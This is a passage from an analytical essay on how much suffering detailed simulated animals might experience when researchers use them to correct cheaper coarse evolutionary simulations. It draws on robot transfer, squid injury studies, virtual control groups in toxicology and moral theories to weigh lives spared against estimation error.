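Someone who wants a working robot loses little by avoiding gaits that the simulation gets wrong. The transferability approach found a gait that covered 1.09 metres, which may be good enough even though the real robot could have walked about 1.5. A designer can also leave some checks until the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and a separate program then recalculated the final result in exact fractions.

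A researcher who wants to know what evolution would do can't limit the search to animals that the coarse model simulates accurately. In the foraging example, selecting against any animal whose predicted error was above 0.1 units would keep the population at about 4 hours of foraging. The two models would then agree closely, but the answer would be wrong, because animals simulated in detail would evolve to forage for 9.4 hours. If tool use or intelligence first appears in animals that are hard to model, the same rule could make it seem much rarer than it is.

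Checking only the winner doesn't help either, because the animals alive at the end may all be accurately modelled descendants of the wrong survivors.

The researcher could instead treat the predicted disagreement as a warning and simulate detailed animals wherever it is high. They would then have to correct the coarse model there, which Mouret and colleagues found harder. Their comparison may be too pessimistic about correction, since the alternative models they tested had to learn the whole score from robot tests. A model like Kennedy and O'Hagan's has less to learn, because it starts from the simulation and learns only the difference.

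### Leaving out pain

A researcher who wants coarse animals to be unable to suffer has a strong reason to leave out whatever process produces pain. But natural selection probably shaped that process because of its effects on behaviour. If it changes an animal's behaviour in ways that affect how many offspring the animal leaves, a model without it will be wrong about which animals succeed.

Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014), in *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, tested part of this argument on squid. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, and sensitization means an animal reacts more strongly after an injury. They put injured and uninjured squid in with predatory fish and gave some injured squid a drug that prevented sensitization. About 75% of uninjured squid escaped, compared with about 50% of injured squid with normal sensitization and about 25% of those without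 it.

Imagine a species with the same escape rates, in which every animal meets one predator. Cautious animals have a 20% chance of already being injured when they meet it, and bold ones have a 40% chance. Bold animals that escape leave 10% more offspring because they find more food. The table shows how well the bold type does under three models.

| Model | Injured animals that escape | Breeding success of bold animals relative to cautious ones |
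|---|---|---|
| Injury and sensitization | 50% | +2% |
| Injury without sensitization | 25% | −7% |
| Injury has no effect | 75% | +10% |

The bold type slowly takes over when the model includes sensitization but dies out when it doesn't. If the model leaves out injury altogether, the bold type still takes over, but far too quickly. Omitting sensitization lowers average survival among cautious animals only from 70% to 65%, so a researcher who checked only that average might think the error harmless.

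The squid experiment concerns sensitization, which may not be the same as pain. *Sensitization after an Injury Increases Survival*, a student journal's account of the experiment, notes that scientists don't believe squid feel pain as humans do. The result shows that how squid process injuries affects their survival, but not that any feeling does. The conflict arises mainly on functionalist views, because if only living bodies can feel, a simulation could safely include all of this processing.

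### Would a rule for avoidance be enough?

An obvious reply is that the coarse model only needs to include the effects of pain. The researcher could measure how injured animals behave in detailed runs and add a rule such as "after an injury, flee from predators at twice the usual distance". In the example with bold and cautious animals, even a table entry of 50% for injured animals would give the right answer.

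This should work under conditions close to those in which the researcher measured the behaviour. But injury often changes several things at once. According to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, injured squid flee from greater distances and squirt ink more readily. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* reports that they also react more strongly to things they see and are more likely to join other squid when there are signs of a predator. In one species of octopus, an arm injury made the injured area more sensitive but had little effect on defensive behaviour in general.

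*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes trout that normally avoided unfamiliar objects but stopped after researchers injected acid into their lips. Morphine restored the avoidance. A rule fitted to squid would make injured animals more alert, which would be wrong for these trout.

A simple table soon becomes impractical. If the right response depends on ten features, such as hunger, light and the distance to shelter, and each has three levels, the table needs 59,049 entries. Most of them would have to be guessed or interpolated, and selection would favour animals that benefit from the mistakes. For example, if the coarse model made injured animals more alert but left out the feeding time they lose by hiding, slightly injured animals might do better than healthy ones, and the population could evolve to seek out small injuries.

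The researcher could replace the table with a more general model, in which an injury creates a signal that competes with hunger, affects learning and fades as the wound heals. Such a model might still predict behaviour correctly if the predators or the climate changed. But a signal that does all this has much of the organisation that functionalists associate with pain, so the animals in the improved coarse model might suffer too. The change would raise both the correlation ρ and the suffering ratio *r*.

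This rejoinder shows that accurate behaviour might require suffering, not that it always does. Simple organisms can avoid harm, probably without feeling anything. Even a model that needed something like pain might not need severe pain. If mild pain is enough to make an injured animal hide before it looks for food, pain ten times as bad would lead to the same behaviour and the same survival rate. But nobody knows how to adjust the intensity of feeling in a program or confirm that the adjustment worked.

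A fitted rule is probably enough for a question about a few generations in familiar conditions. But over a long history, selection keeps producing animals and situations the researcher didn't measure, so the rule needs repeated testing.

### Checking again during a run

Mouret and colleagues considered the simpler option of doing all the robot tests before evolution began, but they spread the tests over the run so that later ones could concentrate on the high-scoring controllers the population moves towards. The same reasoning applies to detailed simulated lives, though a fixed schedule may waste some of them while the population is hardly changing.

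The researcher can use information from the coarse runs to decide when to simulate new detailed lives, so monitoring requires none. Several events could trigger a check:

- The animals' traits or environment move outside the range of earlier detailed lives.
- A variant spreads much faster than earlier ones did.
- Small changes to uncertain settings make a large difference to the coarse result.
- A trait that the researcher is studying appears for the first time.

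The third trigger follows Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis's proposal that simulators should give a confidence estimate with each score. One way to estimate confidence is to repeat a simulation with different values for a parameter such as friction and see how much the result varies.

In the foraging example, a check has to measure how much food an extra hour adds, by comparing detailed animals that forage for slightly different lengths of time. A researcher might instead simulate detailed animals only at the population's current day length, say 6 hours, and find that they average 0.50 units of food an hour, not 0.565. Refitting the coarse model to this average wouldn't stop the population from evolving longer days, because 0.50 is still more than the 0.3 units that an hour of foraging burns. Even refitting at 20 hours would give a rate of 0.325, which is still above 0.3. But between 9 and 11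 hours, each extra hour brings only 0.29 units, less than it burns, so selection should no longer favour a longer day.

Simulating ten randomly chosen animals in detail can't reliably catch an exploit until about 26% of the population carries it. With a 20% advantage, a variant goes from 1% to 26% in about 20 generations and reaches about 93% after 20 more. Picking animals that carry a fast-spreading variant is more efficient, though the researcher must then weight the results to estimate the population average. After finding an exploit, the researcher can correct the coarse model and restart from a saved population in which the variant was still rare. This takes more coarse runs, but the earlier detailed lives can still be used.

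On a fixed schedule, the number of detailed lives grows in proportion to the length of the history and the number of histories.

| Coarse histories | Generations in each | Lives with 10 per check, every 20 generations | Lives with 79 per check, every 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 3,950 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 39,500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 395,000 |

Detecting a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation at a correlation of 0.95 required the higher number per check. Even the largest total is about a five-hundredth of the 200 million lives in one detailed history. Histories that produce similar animals can also share checks.

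If the researcher runs a check only when the population reaches trait values that haven't been tested, the number of checks depends on how the traits change. A single trait that drifts up and down at random often returns to tested values, so a history 100 times as long needs only about ten times as many checks. But when three or more traits drift independently, the population rarely returns to the same combination, and the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history.

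These counts assume that the required precision per check stays the same, but errors in an advantage build up over a longer history. If one life measures the error in an advantage with a standard deviation of *s*, then *N* lives at the start leave a variance of

*T*²*s*²/*N*

in the logarithm of the ratio after *T* generations. Dividing the same *N* lives equally among *K* checks, each used to correct *T*/*K* generations, gives *K* × (*T*/*K*)² × *s*²*K*/*N*, which is the same total. A thousand lives at the start are therefore no more precise than 20 lives at each of 50 checks, and only the repeated checks can show that the coarse model's error has changed.

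## Weighing the lives spared against the risk of wrong conclusions

Simulating more lives in detail makes the correction to the coarse simulation more precise, but each one may add suffering. To decide how many to simulate, the researcher has to compare that suffering with the harm a wrong answer would do.

### How many lives to simulate

Let *w* be the expected suffering of one detailed life and *V* the variance of the difference between the detailed and coarse results in a pair. With *n* pairs, the correction has an expected squared error of *V*/*n*. Suppose that the harm from a wrong answer is proportional to the squared error, so that an error twice as large does four times the harm, and let *K* be the harm per unit of squared error. The total expected harm is then

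*wn* + *KV*/*n*.

One more life adds *w* and lowers the second term by about *KV*/*n*². The total is smallest when these are equal, which gives

*n* = √(*KV*/*w*).

In the foraging example, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.05, so *V* is 0.0025. Suppose *K*/*w* is 1,000,000, which makes an error of 0.01 in the estimated success rate as bad as 100 detailed lives. The best number of lives is then √2,500, or 50. If one unit of harm is the suffering in one detailed life, the 50 lives contribute 50 units and the remaining error contributes another 50, for a total of 100. With ten lives the total would be 260 units, nearly all of it from error, and with 100 lives it would be 125.

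Nobody can measure *K*/*w*, but a moderate error in estimating it adds little harm. If a researcher's estimate is too high or too low by a factor of four, they simulate twice or half as many lives as they should, and the total harm is 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is off by a factor of 100, the total harm is about five times the minimum.

The formula leaves out the coarse runs. If they might also contain suffering, the researcher has to count them, as in the earlier savings table.

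### What the answer is for

Suppose the keepers of a large nature reserve use the estimate to decide how much extra food to put out. Too little leaves animals hungry, and too much leads to overcrowding. If the estimate is wrong by 0.01, each animal's suffering increases by a thousandth of the suffering in one detailed life. With 100,000 animals, the added suffering equals that of 100 detailed lives, as in the calculation above. The table compares this use of the estimate with others.

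| Purpose | *K*/*w* | Detailed lives as bad as an error of 0.01 | Best number of detailed lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle curiosity | 400 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Science | 40,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Feeding 100,000 animals | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Feeding 10 million animals | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

The figures for curiosity and science are only illustrations. *K* grows in proportion to the number of animals affected, but the best number of detailed lives grows with the square root of *K*, so a decision that affects 100 times as many animals justifies ten times as many detailed lives.

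For idle curiosity, the formula gives an optimum of one detailed life, but it assumes that the researcher will correct the coarse result. Leaving the coarse bias of 0.04 in place does only 0.64 units of harm, while simulating one life and using its imprecise correction does 2 units. With a bias of that size, a correction is worth making only if *K*/*w* is above about 3,900. The researcher has to guess the size of the bias to make this choice, because measuring it would require simulating detailed lives.

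A researcher doesn't need to simulate 500 lives at the start just because the result may later become the basis for a decision that affects millions. If they keep the records of the first ten, they can add more when somebody needs a more precise answer.

Squared error is a poor measure of harm when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the keepers will put out food only if foraging success is below 0.25, and the corrected estimate is 0.26. The chance that the true value is below 0.25 is about 25% with ten lives, and about 8% with 50 lives and the same estimate. If the threshold were 0.15, ten lives would leave almost no doubt that the true value is above it, so simulating another 40 would cause suffering with almost no chance of changing the decision.

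### Errors that more lives do not reduce

If a bias β remains after the correction, the total harm becomes

*wn* + *K*(*V*/*n* + β²).

The new term doesn't contain *n*, so the best number of lives is the same as before, however large the bias is.

In the earlier example with droughts, a researcher who simulates only wet years in detail leaves a bias of 0.02. The differences vary less within wet years, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so at a *K*/*w* of 1,000,000 the formula gives only 30 lives. The total appears to be 60 units, lower than the 100 for a random sample, but the hidden bias adds 400, making the true total 460. The 95% interval extends only about 0.01 either side of 0.28, so it excludes the true value of 0.26.

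It can therefore be worth simulating some lives of a different kind, such as those in droughts or late generations. If the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden bias of 0.02, the expected harm from that bias is 40 units. A check certain to find and remove it would be worth up to 40 lives, and a check with a 50% chance of doing so would be worth up to 20.

A wrong result might also lead somebody to repeat the whole study in detail. For average foraging success, a repeat takes about 102 detailed lives, so a 10% chance of a repeat adds as much expected suffering as the ten lives. For a whole evolutionary history, a repeat takes 200 million lives. The earlier schedule of checks with 3,950 lives per history therefore spares lives overall, compared with the one with 500, if it lowers the chance of a detailed repeat by more than about 1 in 58,000. People might also repeat a study with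 a correct result because they didn't trust it, so publishing the evidence for the correction helps.

### Virtual control groups in animal research

Toxicologists face a similar choice with real animals. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it usually gives the drug to animals at several doses and compares them with a control group that doesn't receive it. *Introducing the concept of virtual control groups into preclinical toxicology testing* (2020) proposed replacing the control group with records of control animals from past studies, which could reduce the number of animals in a standard study by up to about 25%.

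The *Standard Operating Procedure for the Implementation of Virtual Control Groups* from VICT3R, a European consortium of drug companies and research institutions, describes the method. Researchers search a database for past control animals of the same species, strain and sex, preferably from the same laboratory and supplier. They also match the housing, the dosing schedule and the vehicle, the substance that carries the drug. For rats, they then keep only animals whose starting weight was within the treated animals' range, and draw a group from these at random. If too few past animals match, they can use a hybrid design, which combines virtual controls with a smaller number of living ones.

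Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rat toxicology studies*, tested the idea on 40 past studies by the drug company Roche. They built 100 virtual control groups for each study and recalculated the effect of each dose on three liver enzymes. In 46.9% of the 657 comparisons, all 100 recalculated effects fell within the original study's 95% interval, which they called full agreement. In 2.6% none did, and the rest were mixed. They deliberately matched the animals loosely, ignoring the laboratory, supplier and dosing vehicle, so closer matching might improve agreement. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because the original control groups had only 4 to 14 animals of each sex and many intervals were wide.

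In all 17 cases of full disagreement, the living controls had unusually high or low enzyme levels compared with controls in other studies. An unrecorded factor, such as rough handling, may have affected every animal in the study. If so, only the living controls would reveal it. Paired simulations share their weather and predators for the same reason.

When Duchateau-Nguyen and colleagues kept half of the living controls, full agreement rose to 76.7% and full disagreement fell to a single comparison. But half of each hybrid group came from the control group it was compared with, which weakens this evidence for hybrid designs. The researchers attribute the improvement purely to this overlap. A fairer test would compare the hybrid group with a second living control group from the same study.

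Other researchers have asked whether virtual controls change a study's main conclusion, which is usually the highest dose that causes no significant harm. In *Virtual Control Groups in Nonclinical Research*, Laura Lotfi and colleagues at Charles River, a company that runs animal studies for drug developers, reanalysed 20 studies. According to Kelder, in *Virtual Control Groups*, an article on the company's website, this dose never changed, but the researchers interpreted some laboratory tests and tissue samples differently. Sadekova (2026), who manages the company's virtual control product, describes the result as "complete concordance" on study decisions in *Virtual Control Groups Have Reached an Inflection Point in Drug Safety Testing*.

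The European Medicines Agency's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)* (2026) relies on eight reanalysed rat studies. Each reanalysis again found the same highest harmless dose as the original study, although some findings disappeared and new ones appeared. As with the tests of emulators, occasional failures are still possible, since eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and 20 out of 20 with up to 14%.

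The draft opinion would allow virtual controls only in preliminary rat studies that help researchers choose doses for a later, more formal study. This fits the decision rule, because *K* is lower when researchers have a chance to catch a mistake in the later study. Bringezu reports in *VICT3R Virtual Control Groups Towards Qualification and Regulatory Acceptance* that the agency also advised the consortium to aim for full replacement in the formal studies, with hybrid designs as a step towards it.

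The answer also depends on what counts as agreement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups*, reanalysed two 13-week rat studies from Korea. Only 25% to 40% of the statistical results for laboratory tests were the same with virtual controls. When they instead compared the direction and size of the changes, every laboratory result counted as reproduced, but they also counted changes in opposite directions as reproduced if these were within normal variation. In one study, the treated males' body weights never differed significantly from those of the living controls, but they differed from those of the virtual controls at 12 of 14 time points.

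Past controls can also become outdated. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* (Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues, 2023) reports that anaesthesia protocols influenced rats' electrolyte levels, which could bias comparisons between studies that used different protocols. *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data* (Dammann, Vaas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for shifts in control data and keeps only the data since the latest one. It works reliably when the shift is moderately large and there are enough animals after it, so it could miss a small or recent shift. One reason Kelder gives for using hybrid designs is that they keep supplying new control data.

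Another approach is to infer what the current study's controls would have looked like from its treated animals, which lived under the same conditions. *GanCtrl*, a generative AI method, does this.

If regulators reject a study with virtual controls, the company may have to repeat it. A study that normally uses 40 rats needs 30 with virtual controls. If every rejected study is repeated with all 40, virtual controls save animals only if regulators reject fewer than a quarter of the studies.

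### Where the comparison fails

Virtual controls replace only the animals that don't receive the drug. Since a high dose may make an animal very ill, removing a quarter of the animals this way probably removes less than a quarter of the suffering. A coarse simulation could replace nearly all of the detailed lives, including the worst ones.

Records of past controls can mislead because those rats lived under different conditions, but they were real rats, with working livers and all the other processes that toxicologists might not know how to model. A coarse animal can share its detailed partner's conditions exactly, but it lacks some of the processes that determine the result. Stored records of earlier detailed lives therefore resemble virtual controls more closely than coarse runs do.

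Laboratory rats also change slowly, and breeders try to keep them uniform. In a simulation of evolution, the animals are supposed to change, and a newly evolved species has no past records.

Finally, a toxicologist usually chooses among a few widely spaced doses, so a moderate error in an enzyme level may not affect the choice. But over a long evolutionary history, an error as small as the one in the freezers' advantage can change which type dominates. The success of virtual controls at picking a dose is therefore weak evidence that a similar method could predict such a history.

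### Moral views on ten detailed lives

The decision rule assumes that suffering in one life can be weighed against benefits to others. Many people reject this or accept it only within limits. If the researcher simulates ten young animals in detail, chosen at random from the species in the running example, nine or ten will probably die before they can breed.

Someone who adds up suffering across beings would compare the totals, counting an animal's pain equally whether it lives in a simulation or in the reserve. In the example with 100,000 animals in the reserve, using the uncorrected coarse result does 1,600 units of harm, while simulating ten lives brings the total down to 260. Refusing to simulate them would spare ten animals but leave those in the reserve to suffer far more. This view would require simulating 40 more lives, since the total is lowest at 50. It would forbid simulating even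 one out of idle curiosity. It also sets no upper limit on the number of detailed lives, and if *K*/*w* were 10^14, the rule would recommend 500,000.

Others believe that some suffering is so extreme that no benefit can outweigh it. When a predator eats an animal alive, the research benefits others and does nothing to ease the animal's pain. If one life in ten includes suffering this bad, ten lives have a 65% chance of including at least one such case, so this view would forbid simulating them if the only benefit was knowledge. However, a researcher who aims to minimize extreme suffering could still simulate them to prevent more of it elsewhere. *K* would then count only the extreme suffering that a wrong answer would cause.

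A common objection to this view is that pain can vary in very small steps. If no amount of moderate pain is as bad as one case of extreme pain, then somewhere on the scale there must be two almost identical pains where no amount of the milder one is as bad as one case of the other. A defender can reply that the boundary may be vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, and that being eaten alive is clearly on the extreme side. Taken strictly, the view also implies that a one-in-a-million chance of extreme suffering outweighs any amount of knowledge, which would rule out most coarse runs too. Defenders can ignore chances below some level, but they have to choose that level.

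A third objection is that it is wrong to create a being in order to use it. The ten animals would exist only because a researcher wanted a number, and the researcher would have chosen the world in which they starve. They can't consent, and they gain nothing from the result. If this wrongs each animal, simulating ten instead of a hundred reduces the number of wrongs but doesn't make any of them acceptable. One reply is that an animal with a good life has no complaint, since it would otherwise never have existed. But parents who had a child to use in a painful experiment would do wrong even if the child's life was good overall. The reply is also weak when most of the animals die soon after birth.

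If this objection holds, the researcher could not simulate any of the ten lives and would have only coarse runs with wide error margins. The researcher might still be allowed to observe detailed animals that somebody had created for their own sake and given good lives. Those animals would show how well the coarse model predicts learning or memory, but they would reveal little about hunger or predators. Correcting the coarse model with them alone would leave out harsh conditions, as simulating only wet years would.

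Animal researchers already use a more practical standard, the three Rs: replacing animals where possible (replacement), using no more than necessary (reduction), and making their lives less harsh (refinement). ICMRA (2026), a coalition of medicines regulators, notes that in some regions researchers may use animals only if there is no suitable alternative. Researchers can apply this standard without agreeing on whether suffering can be added up, and it gives them something specific to check.

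Replacement would require the researcher to show, before simulating the ten lives, that the question can't be answered with models unlikely to be sentient. Reduction means using the fewest lives needed for a useful answer, which may be more than ten. In most of the Roche studies, the original design had less than a 25% chance of detecting a difference in liver enzymes between treated and control animals. Ten lives would also usually be too few to detect a small bias in the foraging example, so a researcher who needs to detect one may make the animals suffer without answering the question.

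Refinement is harder in a simulation of evolution, because painkillers or extra food would change which animals survive. But the program can stop simulating an animal once its death is certain. If a hawk has caught it and it can't escape, the rest of its death adds nothing to an estimate of survival. Stopping when death is only nearly certain would bias the estimate. Suppose the program stops each life at a point where 99% of animals die. Of 1,000 young, about 960 reach this point, and about 10 of those would have survived. Survival would then appear to be 4% instead of 5%, so a stable population would seem to be dying out. In a larger study, the researcher could avoid this bias by continuing to simulate one in ten of these animals, chosen at random, and counting each as ten. This spares 90% of them the final stage but makes the estimate less precise.

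The three Rs don't determine whether a question is worth asking. A careful study motivated by idle curiosity could satisfy all three and still be wrong according to every other view.

### If cheaper answers lead to more simulations

A design that uses a tenth as many detailed lives reduces total suffering only if people run fewer than ten times as many studies. They might run more than that, because the method saves computing time that they can spend on further questions. It also makes simulations easier to justify, so people who would have run none because of the suffering might now accept ten lives each.

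Suppose a civilization has enough computing power to simulate 1,020 detailed lives a year and uses all of it. Without coarse runs, each question takes 102 detailed lives, so it can answer ten questions. With the method, each question takes ten detailed lives plus coarse runs that use as much computing power as two more. The civilization can then answer 85 questions, but it still simulates 850 detailed lives, only 17% fewer than before.

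Something similar could happen with real animals. Duchateau-Nguyen and colleagues mention that virtual controls could help with the limited supply of monkeys for research. Suppose a laboratory can get 120 monkeys a year and each study uses 40, so it can run three studies. If virtual controls replace the living ones and each study then needs only 30 monkeys, the laboratory can run four studies and still use all 120.

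The extra studies may be worthwhile. Someone who judges by total suffering would welcome another study if it prevented more harm than it caused. But when simulations become easier to run, people who run more of them may well choose less important questions. The three Rs also apply to each study separately, so every study could meet the standard while the total suffering in simulations kept rising.

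A cap on the total number of detailed lives would prevent this. If the cap were 500 a year, better methods would let people answer more questions, but the number of detailed lives could not exceed 500. To do the least harm under a cap, the civilization should divide the lives among questions in proportion to √(*KV*). With equal variances, a question whose errors matter 100 times as much would get ten times as many lives. The civilization should also be free to leave part of the allowance unused, or researchers may use the rest on trivial questions.

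The cap should limit expected suffering as well as the number of lives. Otherwise people could simulate the same number of longer or harsher lives, or switch to models just below the threshold for a detailed run. Counting each coarse run at its suffering ratio *r* would close the second loophole, but people would disagree about *r*, and those who wanted more simulations would have a reason to argue for a low figure.

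A cap also has to cover everyone who can run detailed simulations. If one group limits itself to 500 lives and another ignores the limit, the total can still grow. To enforce the cap, inspectors would probably need to see what large computers are running and distinguish a detailed simulated animal from a coarse one in somebody else's code.
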